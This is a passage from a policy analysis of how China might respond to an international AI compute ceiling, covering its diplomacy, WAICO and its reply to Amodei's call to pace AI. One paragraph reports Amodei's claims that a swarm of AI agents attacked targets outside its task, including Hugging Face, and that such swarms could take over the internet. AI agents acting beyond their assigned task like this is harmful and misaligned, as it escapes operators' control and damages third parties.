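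A month later, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs gave the charge its own chapter in *US Hegemony and Its Perils* (2023). The chapter, which China Daily (2023) reprinted, first accuses the United States of monopolising intellectual property, then says that American trade pressure in the 1980s cut Japanese chipmakers' market share from 50 to 10 per cent. It goes on to cite the treatment of Huawei, the sanctions on more than 1,000 Chinese enterprises, the controls on AI and other advanced technologies, and the lobbying of Japan and the Netherlands to restrict chip exports. The ministry uses the Japanese case to argue that Washington suppresses any serious competitor, even an ally.

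The phrase "over-stretching" national security also appears in this report. When Xi warned against it in July 2026, his diplomats had been making the same charge over chips and Huawei for more than three years. This makes it more likely that he had the export controls in mind, as many observers thought.

China's choice of words depends on the audience. It uses "hegemony" in direct attacks on American policy and in state media such as the broadcaster CGTN (2025), which described US chip measures as a bid to keep hegemony. In texts that it wants other countries to endorse, China usually criticises monopoly instead. The 2023 Initiative opposes "technological monopolies", and in August 2026 the foreign ministry's coordinator for AI warned against letting "a few countries or companies" monopolise AI resources (Sun (2026), in *Remarks at the Convening on AI and Human Development*). Beijing would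 probably use the harsher term, "hegemony", for a ceiling proposed by Washington alone.

Cai Cuihong, a professor at Fudan University in Shanghai, linked the complaint about hegemony to the claim about development in a 2026 article for *Qiushi*, the Party's leading journal. Tracking People's Daily's *Cai Cuihong on the Nature & Harms of America's Digital Hegemony* translates it in full. Cai argues that US export controls and similar barriers keep delaying countries that started late and magnify their existing disadvantages. She also objects that global governance prioritizes issues such as AI safety, while developing countries struggle to get their requests for capacity-building onto the agenda. A signed article does not commit the government to a position, even when it appears in *Qiushi*, but her objection would apply almost unchanged to a compute ceiling because it is a safety measure.

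### The argument in steps

No Chinese official appears to have used these ideas against a ceiling in public. Put together, they would make roughly this argument:

1. AI has become a condition of development.
2. A ceiling at current levels fixes each country's present share of AI capability.
3. Present shares partly reflect American export controls.
4. The ceiling would therefore make permanent a disadvantage that one country imposed on others.
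5. All peoples have a right to development, and states must remove obstacles to it, so China may refuse.

Chinese leaders clearly believe that China's own development depends on AI, since Xi calls AI a new engine of growth. Poorer countries have more modest needs. Writing for the state-run news site ECNS (2026), the Shanghai scholars Hao Shinan and Liu Jiaqi list affordable computing power, open-source models, trained people, and applications in health care, agriculture and education. None of these requires the largest training run in the world. The premise that development depends on AI therefore supports a right to use and adapt AI, but it supports a right to frontier training only if the other benefits depend on that training.

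A national freeze would fix present shares of compute by design, but a uniform per-run ceiling would let everyone else catch up with the leader's largest run. American companies would still have more chips, as well as the models they had already trained. But the treaty would not protect that advantage, and Chinese companies could reduce it by building data centres.

Epoch AI's estimate of China's small share of frontier chips does not show how many China would have bought without export controls. Xiong (2025) claims in a research poster that losing its leading suppliers set China's technical capabilities back to their 2018 level. *Backfire* (2025), from the American think tank ITIF, emphasises how the controls have stimulated Chinese industry. It cites Huawei's claim to have replaced more than 13,000 components in 2023 and reports that Huawei can now offer a substitute for Nvidia's H20. Even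 Cai calls the United States the "first-mover" in digital technology, so some of its lead must be older than the controls.

An official who presented China's share as an imposed disadvantage would have to admit that the controls had worked, which would be awkward given Beijing's own statements. Mao said in October 2022 that the controls "hobble" Chinese companies, but in the same answer said that they cannot hold back China's development. A CGTN commentary (2025) said the controls had fallen short of their goal, citing chip exports that roughly doubled between 2018 and 2024, to more than 1.1 trillion yuan. Total chip exports, however, are poor evidence about supplies of the most advanced chips.

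Both claims could still be true if the controls reduce China's computing power now but strengthen its chip industry later. A national freeze would then come at a particularly bad time for Beijing, because China would already have lost computing power but would not yet have the stronger industry.

A ceiling would not have to keep China behind permanently. A treaty could expire, give latecomers room to grow, or require Washington to lift its chip controls. Without a ceiling, those controls stay in place, and their stated purpose is to keep China behind. A ceiling would limit China's losses if its leaders expect the gap to widen, but a national freeze would take away a success they were counting on if they expect to catch up within a few years. Which of these they expect probably matters more than anything in the 1986 Declaration on the Right to Development.

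### Does the right cover frontier training by China?

China can base its claim to the right on Article 1, which covers "all peoples", rich or poor. Subedi accepts that, in a broad sense, every country is still developing. The white paper describes China as the world's largest developing country and says it will long remain in "the primary stage of socialism", the Party's term for an economy that cannot yet meet its people's needs.

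Subedi, however, reads the right as mainly about the social and economic development of developing countries, especially the least developed. The white paper reported that China was already in the UN's "high human development" group in 2014, ranking 90th of 188 countries. Hao and Liu call China the world's second AI power, citing an index published in July 2026. The Declaration also defines development as rising well-being for the whole population, with a fair distribution of the benefits. A company that trains the largest model yet might contribute to that, though only indirectly.

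Another difficulty is that the right to development belongs to "all peoples", including Americans. If it protected unlimited training runs in China, it would protect them equally in the United States, and the country with the most chips would gain the most. The right is a much better basis for demanding the same limit as everyone else than for demanding no limit.

### What the Global South would lose

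A uniform per-run ceiling at today's frontier would hardly affect most developing countries at first, since few besides China are likely to have enough chips for a run of that size. But a national freeze would hurt them badly, because a country with a few hundred advanced chips could never have more.

Defenders of the Chinese argument have two replies. One, from Cai, is that dependence itself harms development. She argues that the United States confines poorer countries to low-value roles, such as paying to use American models through an API, which connects a customer's software to a model running elsewhere. She adds that once foreign platforms are embedded in a country's economy, they influence how it stores data and updates its systems. The suspension of non-US nationals' access to two Anthropic models in June 2026 illustrates the risk of dependence.

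Dependence on foreign suppliers is a weaker objection to a per-run ceiling than it looks, because countries could still train their own models below the limit and their suppliers could not train larger ones. Sun says China already supports other countries in developing models in their own languages. Such models should not take a record amount of compute. Dependence is a stronger objection to a freeze on total compute, or to a per-run ceiling that left the chip controls in place.

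The other reply is that a limit that affects two countries at first could later affect dozens. As chips and algorithms improve, a training run that only a few companies can afford now may be within reach of a university in ten years. The lower the treaty's cap, the sooner it would affect more countries. A cap as low as the one in the 2025 draft treaty would restrict middle-income countries quite early.

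A ceiling at current levels would leave today's frontier models legal, and they could keep getting cheaper and spreading. Poorer countries would eventually miss out on the ordinary tools that developers would have derived from the larger models the ceiling banned. That loss could be large, and everyone else would share it. It would be worth accepting only if the larger models were dangerous enough.

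### Critics and defenders

Critics accuse Beijing of using the right to development to deflect scrutiny of its own conduct. The charge is plausible because the white paper ranks development first, which means the government can answer questions about political freedom with figures on poverty. At the October 2022 briefing where Mao condemned the chip controls, a reporter asked about a UN Human Rights Council vote on Xinjiang. Mao replied that the issues there "are not about human rights" and that the result showed developing countries rejecting the "politicization" of the subject.

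Critics accuse China of courting poorer countries over AI for its own advantage. In *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Lin Jian's Regular Press Conference on July 16, 2026*, a reporter from Chinese state television asked about claims that Beijing was seeking the Global South's support in order to dominate AI, and about The Economist's description of Chinese open-source AI as a trap. Tracking People's Daily argues that Cai's article also serves a domestic purpose, by helping to justify spending on Chinese substitutes for American technology and the costs this imposes on Chinese companies. It also faults Cai for treating American companies and the American state as one actor, when the two often clash.

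Beijing's defenders cite China's record on poverty. The white paper credits China with lifting 700 million people out of poverty, more than 70 per cent of the global reduction. People's Daily's *China offers enlightenment for world's human rights undertakings* presents this record as a lesson for other countries, as one would expect from the Party's own newspaper. Tracking People's Daily is more useful evidence because it criticizes Cai yet still predicts that her argument will be well received in the developing world, mainly because of American policy over the past ten years.

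An argument can serve the interests of the government making it and still be correct, so Beijing's motive matters more for predicting what it would do than for judging the argument. If the leadership sincerely holds the doctrine, it would want chips, access and help for poorer countries in return for accepting a ceiling. If it uses the doctrine mostly to deflect limits, it could drop the doctrine as soon as a ceiling looked advantageous.

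### The same right as an argument for a ceiling

Sun said in Xi'an in August 2026 that "when security is not guaranteed, there will not be any development." He then repeated the usual line about equal emphasis on development and security, but his first statement makes development depend on security, at least in the worst case. AI that nobody controls would be an obstacle to development if it could disable power grids or banks, and many of the people it harmed would live in countries that had never trained a large model.

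The Declaration supplies most of the remaining steps in the argument. It gives states a duty to cooperate in removing obstacles to development, and its preamble calls international peace and security "essential elements" of the right. Under Article 7, states should work toward disarmament "under effective international control" and use the resources this releases for development, particularly in poorer countries. By analogy, governments could stop enlarging training runs, accept inspection, and use some of the freed computing power to run existing models for countries that have little computing power. The 2016 white paper treats sustainability as a condition of the right, which adds a duty to future generations.

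Some Chinese scholars already lean this way. Backer (2024) collected and translated several of their essays on the 2023 Initiative in *为全球人工智能治理提供中国方案*. Lang Ping of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences reads the Initiative as mainly an effort to avoid risk, and lists the survival and development of humanity as a whole among its concerns. Li Yan of the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a state-linked think tank, argues that unpredictable risks should count as high risks. She also says that AI should not be a winner-takes-all contest, which is compatible with stopping the race.

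Neither Lang nor Sun proposes a ceiling. Lang thinks that a country with strong enough security capabilities can embrace risk instead of fearing it, and that national AI policy is a matter of sovereignty. Sun's examples of danger were malicious use and attacks on critical infrastructure, and the domestic remedies he listed were laws, technical norms and ethical principles. He also called for breaking "resource bottlenecks", which suggests he wants more compute.

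The analogy with disarmament is also imperfect, because a country that gives up missiles loses little it could have used for development, whereas larger training runs might produce the growth Beijing hopes for. Sponsors of a ceiling who wanted to invoke the right to development would first have to convince Chinese leaders that the danger outweighed the lost growth. They would also need to write transfers of computing power to poorer countries into the treaty, because Article 7 pairs disarmament with help for development.

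## What China has sponsored, signed and declined

Since 2023 China has won adoption of one AI resolution at the UN General Assembly, co-sponsored another, signed declarations at summits in Britain and France, and founded an international organisation. It has not signed texts on risk thresholds and military AI. A government gives up little by endorsing a principle, so the texts China did not sign are better evidence of how it would treat a compute ceiling.

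### At the United Nations

On 18 July 2023, three months before Xi announced the 2023 Initiative, China's ambassador spoke at a UN Security Council briefing on the risks of AI. In *2023 Remarks by Ambassador Zhang at the UNSC Briefing on AI*, Zhang (2023) called safety "the bottom line that must be upheld". He wanted testing throughout a system's life, so that people could always "press the stop button at critical moments". He also told leading technology companies to avoid developing or using technologies that might have serious negative consequences. The Initiative was milder, calling for restraint in development only for military AI. In the Chair's Statement of July 2026, China again asked leading companies for prudence.

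Some of Zhang's other demands would complicate a ceiling. He wanted each country to be free to govern AI to suit its own conditions, and he accused "a certain developed country" of seeking technological hegemony through exclusive clubs. He wanted the UN to coordinate AI governance, with developing countries participating fully. But for the Security Council, the one UN body that can bind every member, he proposed little more than a study of AI in conflict.

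The General Assembly adopted its first resolution on AI in March 2024. The United States drafted it, and China was among more than a hundred co-sponsors. Members agreed to promote "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI, protect human rights and personal data, and help poorer countries gain access. The resolution covers only non-military AI and is not legally binding. Washington had tightened its chip export controls five months earlier, so Beijing was willing to back an American text during that dispute, at least when the text imposed no restrictions.

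China's own resolution, also non-binding, followed in July 2024. It calls on members to help developing countries with AI skills, infrastructure and access, and to provide a fair and non-discriminatory environment for business, which is a polite version of Beijing's complaint about export controls. The Assembly adopted it by consensus, with American support. The Shanghai scholars Hao and Liu put the number of co-sponsors at 143 in their article for ECNS.

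In August 2025 the Assembly set the terms of two new bodies in resolution 79/325 (2025). A scientific panel assesses evidence about AI, and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance lets every UN member discuss it. Neither body can impose a limit. Hao and Liu explain that developing countries might still value the Dialogue because, according to the UN, 118 of its 193 members, most of them in the Global South, took part in none of seven major AI governance initiatives.

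The Dialogue first met in Geneva in July 2026. TNW's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026), citing Reuters, says Washington argued there that heavy regulation would stifle breakthroughs, while Beijing presented its cheap open-source models as a public good that could reduce inequality. In this account, neither government asked for a limit on the most capable systems.

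### Summit declarations and military AI

Summits outside the UN have produced more specific texts, and China's record on them is mixed. None of the texts below is legally binding.

| Text | China's decision | What supporters agreed to |
|---|---|---|
| The Hague call to action on military AI, February 2023 | Endorsed | Develop and use military AI responsibly |
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | Signed | Identify shared risks from frontier AI and make policies to address them |
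| UN resolution on autonomous weapons, December 2023 | Abstained | Ask the Secretary-General to report on governments' views |
| Seoul ministerial statement, May 2024 | Did not sign | Work towards shared thresholds for severe risks from frontier AI |
| Seoul blueprint on military AI, September 2024 | Did not endorse | Follow more detailed principles, including human control over nuclear weapons decisions |
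| Paris statement, February 2025 | Signed | Make AI open, inclusive and sustainable |

The Bletchley Declaration is the most useful of these documents to advocates of a compute ceiling. China and the United States both signed it at a summit hosted by Britain, accepting that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm" and that some of the danger came from unintended problems of control. The premise that people may lose control of very large models is missing from China's own AI texts. By signing, China accepted much of that premise, though without tying the danger to any amount of compute. Its delegate, a vice-minister of science and technology, also told the summit that all countries had equal rights to develop and use AI.

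Six months later in Seoul, 27 countries and the European Union agreed to work on thresholds, the levels of risk that would count as severe unless developers took precautions. China attended but did not sign. It may have objected to the content, because defining a threshold is the first step toward limiting a danger. It may equally have objected to the process, since most of the governments at the leaders' session the day before were G7 members or other American partners. Beijing would probably resist a ceiling in any forum if it objected to the content, but it might consider one it had helped draft if it objected only to the process.

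At the same summit, the Chinese company Zhipu AI went further than its government. It joined fifteen other developers in promising to define intolerable risks and, in extreme cases, not to develop or deploy a model whose risks they could not reduce. The promises are voluntary and each company chooses its own thresholds, but a prominent Chinese company would be unlikely to make one abroad if it expected Beijing to object.

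By the Paris summit, the main subject had moved from catastrophic risk to access and economic opportunity, which suited China. China signed the summit statement, while the United States and the United Kingdom declined. Hao and Liu present this contrast as proof of China's commitment to cooperation, but it is weak evidence because signing committed China to nothing beyond its stated positions.

On military AI, China endorsed the general call in The Hague but withheld its support as later texts became more detailed. It did not endorse the Seoul blueprint of September 2024, and neither China nor the United States endorsed the result of the February 2026 meeting in A Coruña, Spain. Yet in November 2024, Xi and President Biden jointly affirmed that people should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. The blueprint contained much the same principle, so China was apparently willing to affirm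 it with the United States after declining a multilateral text that included it.

China has supported one legal ban in this field. In 2018 its diplomats said at UN talks on autonomous weapons that they favoured banning the use of fully autonomous lethal weapons, but not their development. They later defined unacceptable weapons by several features, one of which is that nobody can switch them off after launch. Few armed forces would want a weapon like that, so the ban would restrict China very little. A compute ceiling, by contrast, would restrict development but leave governments and companies free to use existing models.

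China also has not signed the Council of Europe's legally binding convention on AI and human rights. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* lists signatures from Canada, Japan and Israel as well as European states, and the European Union ratified the convention in May 2026. China took no part in the negotiations, and the convention is about rights and democracy, so not signing is weak evidence of China's attitude to technical limits.

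### The World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization

WAICO is China's largest investment in AI diplomacy. Premier Li Qiang proposed it in Shanghai on 26 July 2025 (Asharq Al-Awsat, 2025). Foreign ministry official Ma Zhaoxu said it would start by drafting technical and ethical guidelines and would be open to any willing government, according to Outlook Business' *What's 'World AI Cooperation Organization' Launched by China to Counter Western Dominance*. In February 2026, President Vladimir Putin told Xi that Russia supported the plan. But no country formally announced that it would join until 16 July 2026, when governments signed the founding agreement, according to Reuters' *Twenty-nine countries sign agreement to establish global AI cooperation body*.

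The 29 original signatories include China, although reports disagree. The Indian Express wrote that 29 countries signed "along with China", which would make 30. The Russian government's account, relayed by the news agency Tatar-Inform, gives the signatories as Russia, China and 27 other states. *Five Asean countries join China-led AI group* (Starr, 2026) names 28 members, including China. Adding Pakistan, which the article omits but whose foreign minister signed in Shanghai, brings the total to 29.

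On 30 and 31 July, eight more countries signed: Brunei, Togo, Iran, Sudan, Vietnam, Georgia, Tanzania and Dominica (Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026)). By 9 November there were 38 founding members, according to a foreign ministry spokesperson cited by the financial news service Yicai (2026).

China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, in *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement on the Establishment* (2026), describes WAICO as an independent intergovernmental organisation that follows the purposes of the UN Charter. WAICO aims to promote cooperation and global governance and to keep AI development "beneficial, safe and fair". The Russian news agency Interfax (2026) lists WAICO's main functions as aligning technical standards, helping different systems work together and encouraging open-source development. The Russian business site Klerk.ru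 (2026) adds the coordination of national strategies, joint research and education, and the use of AI in industry and medicine.

Nobody describing the agreement mentions a power to inspect data centres, restrict a member's AI development or punish a breach. A commentary on a state website, *Why China's AI vision is winning the Global South* (2026), predicts that WAICO will become "an active regulatory body", but the functions governments have announced don't support that. Common technical standards could one day help inspectors compare computing facilities, but members would first have to agree to inspections, and most joined for other reasons.

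China's legislature ratified the agreement on 6 November 2026 (Xinhua, *China passes law against cross-border corruption*, 2026). The foreign ministry said that China was the first country to ratify it. A commentary in the state newspaper Economic Daily (2026) argued that cooperation could not wait because AI was advancing fast while governance remained fragmented. It treated the speed of AI as a reason to build institutions faster and did not suggest slowing the technology.

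Russia has also accepted the agreement. Klerk.ru reports that the agreement takes effect on 26 November 2026, but it gives the same date for Russia's decree accepting it, so it may have confused the two.

Beijing is therefore willing to sign and quickly ratify an AI treaty. This matters because many of its other AI commitments are declarations. But as far as the announced functions show, WAICO's members have agreed to cooperate without giving anything up.

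### Who joined, and who did not

The 29 original members are ten countries from Africa, twelve from Asia, four from Latin America (Brazil, Cuba, Nicaragua and Venezuela) and three from Europe (Russia, Belarus and Serbia).

The United States, Japan, South Korea, India and every EU member are not among the signatories. According to the Shanghai government's *WAIC 2026 seals major deals, deepens global ties* (2026), officials from 102 countries and international organisations attended the conference, so most of the governments that came did not sign.

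Starr notes that only four of the original members (China, Brazil, Russia and Malaysia) rank in the top 30 of Tortoise Media's index of AI capacity. The countries that supply the most advanced chips and chipmaking machines are not members of WAICO. The Netherlands and South Korea belong instead to Pax Silica, a group on AI and semiconductor supply chains that the United States launched in December 2025 and leads. WAICO could not enforce a ceiling through the supply chain, because its members do not control the supply of those chips and machines.

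A country can belong to both WAICO and Pax Silica. Kazakhstan does, and Indonesia's coordinating minister for economic affairs, Airlangga Hartarto, told reporters that WAICO was "not necessarily at odds" with Pax Silica. Many of these governments seem to be collecting offers from both sides, so Beijing can't assume they would follow it in either rejecting or accepting a compute ceiling.

### Does the help arrive?

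China has promised developing countries 5,000 places in AI training and seminars over five years. It also plans regional centres for AI applications for members of groups such as the African Union, the Arab League and the Southeast Asian bloc ASEAN. A columnist for South Africa's Mail & Guardian (2026) adds that China will help 30 more countries use Mazu, a weather-warning system that more than 40 national weather agencies already use.

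In September 2026, at the summit of BRICS, a group of large emerging economies, Xi also proposed an open-source community for cooperation on language models, applications and technical training (CKGSB Knowledge's *China's AI push to the Global South* (2026)). That offer would be harder to honour if China adopted its draft controls on exporting Chinese models.

The training pledge is small. It would come to about 27 places per country per year if shared only among WAICO's 37 other founding members, and China has offered it to developing countries in general. Training also does not supply chips. Mazu is better evidence of delivery because weather agencies already use it, but the columnist is enthusiastic about China's programme, and the number of users does not show how well the system works.

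According to TNW, an Asian diplomat told Reuters that China had been "making inroads" in Southeast Asia with capacity-building and that it "portrays itself" as speaking for countries left behind. Most of the promises date from July 2026 or later, so it's too early to judge whether they will reach the people they are meant for.

China could keep all of these promises under a uniform per-run ceiling, because none of them requires training a model larger than any trained before.

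### What Global South governments want

Governments that praise China's programme mostly talk about access. Thailand's prime minister said in Shanghai that emerging economies must be "active contributors to the AI future", according to ECNS. An Indonesian deputy minister, Angga Raka Prabowo, described WAICO as a route to "equitable technology transfer", Starr reports. Kazakhstan's president, Kassym-Jomart Tokayev, thought WAICO could become a leading global institution for AI (Xinhua, *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization*, 2026). Russian deputy prime minister Dmitry Grigorenko instead said membership would help promote Russian AI in foreign markets.

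A few people come closer to opposing limits. Nambaryn Enkhbayar, a former president of Mongolia, told the Shanghai conference that "governance is not about regulating at the very beginning", and that countries must first be able to seize the opportunities of AI (Chen (2026), in *China AI summit hears Global South needs equal access*). He no longer speaks for a government, and he was defending countries at an early stage of AI development. A per-run ceiling at today's frontier would barely affect those countries.

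The commentary on the Chinese state website makes a harsher comparison, saying that powerful countries often used safety and non-proliferation as pretexts for restricting nuclear technology and are now doing something similar with AI. The Indian Express raised a similar worry, and India is outside WAICO. Sponsors of a ceiling will probably hear this objection from many countries besides China.

But some developing countries have gone further towards limits than China. Indonesia and Kenya, both founding members of WAICO, signed the Seoul ministerial statement on risk thresholds, which China did not sign. So did India, Nigeria, Rwanda, Chile and Mexico. These countries evidently supported work on thresholds for the most dangerous systems even though they wanted more access to AI.

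India shares China's goal of wider access to AI but offers a different route to it. India hosted an AI summit in February 2026, and the declaration published by its Ministry of External Affairs (2026) says that AI fulfils its promise only when humanity shares the benefits. China would agree with that statement, but it does not speak for the Indian government.

### Which commitments China accepts, and where a ceiling could be negotiated

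China readily accepts texts that name a goal or a danger and leave each government to decide what to do about it. Leaders of the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation, a Eurasian group in which China is a leading member, took the same approach to AI, with voluntary support for investment and cooperation on rules that respects national sovereignty (Geopolitechs' *AI in Council of Heads of State of the Shanghai Cooperation Organization*). China has also accepted a treaty whose stated purpose is cooperation, but it has held back when other governments moved towards risk thresholds or detailed military rules.

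China has backed an American resolution and signed declarations in Britain and France, so the sponsor of a text matters less to it than Beijing's rhetoric about exclusive clubs suggests. The joint statement on nuclear weapons is the clearest exception to China's dislike of specific limits, but China gave up little by agreeing to it, because neither side was proposing to let a machine decide whether to use them. There are too few cases to be confident whether China objects more to precise limits or to having a minor role in drafting them. A compute ceiling would set a precise limit and require inspections, and China has not yet made that kind of commitment on AI.

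WAICO would be a poor place to negotiate a compute ceiling because the United States is not a member, and a ceiling would be ineffective unless American companies accepted it. The General Assembly includes everyone, but its resolutions are not binding, and those on AI have left out military systems. The Security Council could bind all UN members. China and the United States could each veto a ceiling they opposed, but governments without a permanent seat might see a Council rule as another decision made by a few powerful countries.

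A bargain would more plausibly begin between the United States and China. According to the Mail & Guardian columnist, two countries, presumably these two, hold about 90 per cent of the world's AI data-centre capacity. They could agree on the size of the largest permitted training run, and on how to check each other's compliance, without first persuading 190 governments. The nuclear statement of 2024 is a small precedent for the two countries agreeing on a principle between themselves.

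They would still have reason to take the result to the UN. Beijing has insisted since 2023 that the UN should have the central role, and Rambler News reports that Russia's foreign ministry wants WAICO to treat the UN as the main forum for AI. China would also find it awkward to defend a private deal with Washington after years of criticising small groups of countries. WAICO might then help deliver the training and computing services that poorer members would expect in return.

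Taiwan would be a problem in any of these forums. Its factories make nearly all of the most advanced AI chips, so inspectors tracking production would need its cooperation. But Beijing regards Taiwan as part of China and keeps it out of UN bodies. Negotiators would have to find a way to include the factories without treating Taiwan's government as a party.

How many governments must agree depends on the form of the ceiling. Only a handful of countries could break a per-run ceiling set at today's frontier in its first years, so the two largest powers could start one and invite the rest to join. A freeze on each country's total compute at its present level would need the consent of every country it covered, and many of those governments have just joined an organisation that promises them more compute.

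## How Beijing answered calls to slow AI

On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the American AI company Anthropic, called on AI developers to slow down. China's foreign ministry responded on 14 and 15 September. This exchange comes closest to testing how Beijing would receive a compute ceiling, but the test is imperfect because Amodei did not propose a ceiling and wanted the United States to stay ahead of China. The American and Chinese governments were also starting to discuss AI that autumn, and by late November they had made some of the subjects public.

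### What Amodei asked for

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for slowing AI development. First, AI systems had started helping to build their successors (recursive self-improvement), and he believed this had made progress much faster since about the summer. Second, a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked targets unrelated to their task, including the AI company Hugging Face. He feared that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm with the same faults could take over the entire internet.

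He wanted companies to improve their models more slowly and spend the extra time on safety, but he wrote that "pacing does not mean halting model training or technical progress". His plan had three steps. First, each leading developer would give outside evaluators the kind of access an employee has. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, with government help where the law was an obstacle. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, while taking seriously how hard it is to verify compliance. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk said they agreed with him.

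Amodei's plan describes China as both a rival and a possible partner, but gives much more space to the rivalry. *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026), a critical commentary, reports his argument that democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead over projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party. Amodei wrote that a Chinese lead would pose "grave danger" to the world. He expected those projects to run the risks that American companies were trying to prevent, and thought that even if they avoided disaster, China could dominate democracies militarily.

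He therefore wanted to protect the American lead and, if possible, widen it. According to NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower*, he asked policymakers not to sell China advanced AI chips, to crack down on chip smuggling, and to prevent unauthorised distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the outputs of someone else's. He urged democracies to keep a lead "as large as possible". The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that he also wanted to keep chipmaking equipment from China.

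In Amodei's view, the slowdown and the chip controls support each other. If American companies are a year ahead, they can spend up to a year on safety before a Chinese developer overtakes them, and tighter controls would give them longer. From Beijing's perspective, the same plan gives American companies time to work on safety by delaying Chinese companies.

Amodei's plan for cooperation with China was more ambitious than most news coverage suggested. The public policy specialist Aditya Sinha describes its four levels in *Who gets to set AI's speed?*, published in The New Indian Express. They range from a ban on AI-assisted bioweapons to a full pause. The third is a "speed limit" on recursive self-improvement, which Amodei modeled on SALT, the Cold War arms talks in which Washington and Moscow agreed to cap their missiles.

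Sinha objects that a satellite can count missiles, but a data centre training its own successor looks the same from outside as one answering questions about recipes. Amodei conceded that developers might find ways around limits on inputs. A compute ceiling is such a limit, so it would face the same difficulty, although inspectors can at least count chips. Sinha also notes that Amodei spent three paragraphs on chips and one sentence on sharing incident data with Beijing.

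Amodei's essay included a mutual pause, but only as its most distant possibility. Two months later he was less favourable to the idea. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) called stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because, he argued, authoritarian states must not be the first to build it. He summarised his China policy as coordination on safety "while also holding the line on export controls".

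### The foreign ministry's two answers

On 14 September a Reuters reporter asked about the essay at the foreign ministry's daily briefing. The Chinese news site Guancha printed the exchange in full in *事关AI风险，中方再回应* (2026). The reporter mentioned the call for slower development and Amodei's claim that a Chinese lead in AI would put American national security at risk.

In a two-sentence reply, the spokesperson, Guo Jiakun, said that AI concerns the well-being of all humanity and that everyone should help make it open, inclusive and beneficial. He then condemned what Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of global AI governance* (2026) renders in English as "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition", saying that it would only disrupt global AI governance and was in nobody's interest.

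"Fear-mongering" is a loose translation of Guo's phrase, *sanbo gezhong weixie xushi*. It literally means "spreading all kinds of threat narratives", and Global Times translated it almost that way. An English reader would take "fear-mongering" as a reply to people who are afraid of AI. But a "threat narrative" can just as easily be a story that China is a threat, and the reporter had just repeated one.

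Xinhua's English report leaves out the reporter's remark about China, so its readers would think Guo was dismissing worries about AI safety. In Chinese, he may have been dismissing those worries, fears about China, or both. Global Times mentioned Amodei's claim but reported that he had called China's AI development a threat, when he had written about a Chinese lead. That version makes him sound opposed to China having advanced AI at all, which is what Beijing has complained about since 2023.

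Guo's next answer was longer and calmer. After the briefing on 15 September, a Bloomberg reporter asked him to explain China's view further and to say how China assessed risks such as the use of AI to make biological weapons. Guo said China had noted the American industry's remarks, and he did not criticise them. He added that the faster AI advances, the more important it is to steer it towards good uses, regulate it with care and "promptly strengthen safeguards to prevent it from getting out of control", in the wording of Xinhua's *AI development, governance require practice of true multilateralism* (2026).

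In the rest of his answer, Guo mostly restated established positions. He repeated that China puts equal emphasis on development and security, and he used Xi's July distinction between inherent and secondary risks. He cited the AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0, which Chinese authorities had released the day before. He said that no country or company could find an effective solution alone, and that China supports the UN as the main channel for AI governance.

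Guo's combative answer on Monday and constructive answer on Tuesday did not contradict each other. On Monday he criticised how Americans were talking about AI, and on Tuesday he set out Chinese policy. Both answers are equally official, but Tuesday's is probably the better guide to Beijing's position, because Bloomberg asked its question after the briefing and officials would have had time to prepare a reply.

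Amodei and Guo agreed that AI is advancing very fast and that people could lose control of it. Amodei concluded that developers should slow down until safety catches up. Guo concluded that governments should strengthen safeguards faster, but he did not say whether development should slow. The reporter had asked about biological weapons, but Guo did not mention them and spoke only of preventing abuse and misuse.

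Guo's remark about single countries and companies counts against most of Amodei's plan, which American companies would begin and democratic governments would continue, but not against coordination with China. A compute ceiling negotiated by many countries would meet Guo's condition, though he did not commit to supporting or opposing one.

### State media and the Minister of State Security

Chinese newspapers were harsher than the ministry. Global Times attacked the essay before Guo spoke. In passages that Mint quotes, it said Amodei's real aim was to use technological barriers and "regulatory monopolies" to curb China's AI, preserve Washington's "monopolistic hegemony" and shut China out of global governance. It called this a "silent AI Cold War" that was hypocritical and short-sighted.

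Mint calls the piece an editorial, while The Insider, a Russian-language news outlet summarising a Washington Post report, calls it a column. Either way, it does not commit the government to anything. The newspaper made one argument about safety, that removing China from global AI innovation would raise the "risks of loss of control". Even in a hostile piece, its writers treated loss of control as a real danger.

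China Daily, the state's main English-language newspaper, made a similar case less angrily. According to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese state media counters Anthropic's call to put brakes on AI development*, the newspaper wrote that "a global AI-safety framework that excludes China is not quite global" and compared the American companies' agreement to a club that writes its membership rules before announcing the guest list. It described the agreement as a coordinated response to Chinese competition, meant to slow China's progress, win favourable policy in the United States and keep investors interested.

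China Daily went on to argue that treating AI as a contest with one winner makes shared risks harder to manage, and that China and the United States should work together "where neither can manage the consequences alone". It pointed to the AI dialogue the two governments were planning. This too is only newspaper commentary, but China Daily writes for foreigners, and its editors evidently wanted them to know that China was open to talks.

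The most senior Chinese official in the September coverage was Chen Yixin, the Minister of State Security, who runs China's main civilian intelligence service. That weekend he published an article in *China Cyberspace*, a magazine under the country's internet regulator. In the passage The Insider relays, he accused "some countries" of using their accumulated advantages in AI and talk of protecting national security to restrict other states' access to advanced technology. He wrote that AI had become the main field of technological competition and a new arena for rivalry between major powers. He also criticised the Biden and Trump administrations for their chip sanctions.

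The Insider says Chen directly linked the slowdown proposal to US export controls, but the passage it quotes does not mention the proposal. Chen was also unlikely to be replying to Amodei's essay, which was published on a Saturday. The minister's article appeared in an official magazine that same weekend and was probably finished earlier. Chen's complaint shows what a senior security official already believed about American motives when the essay appeared.

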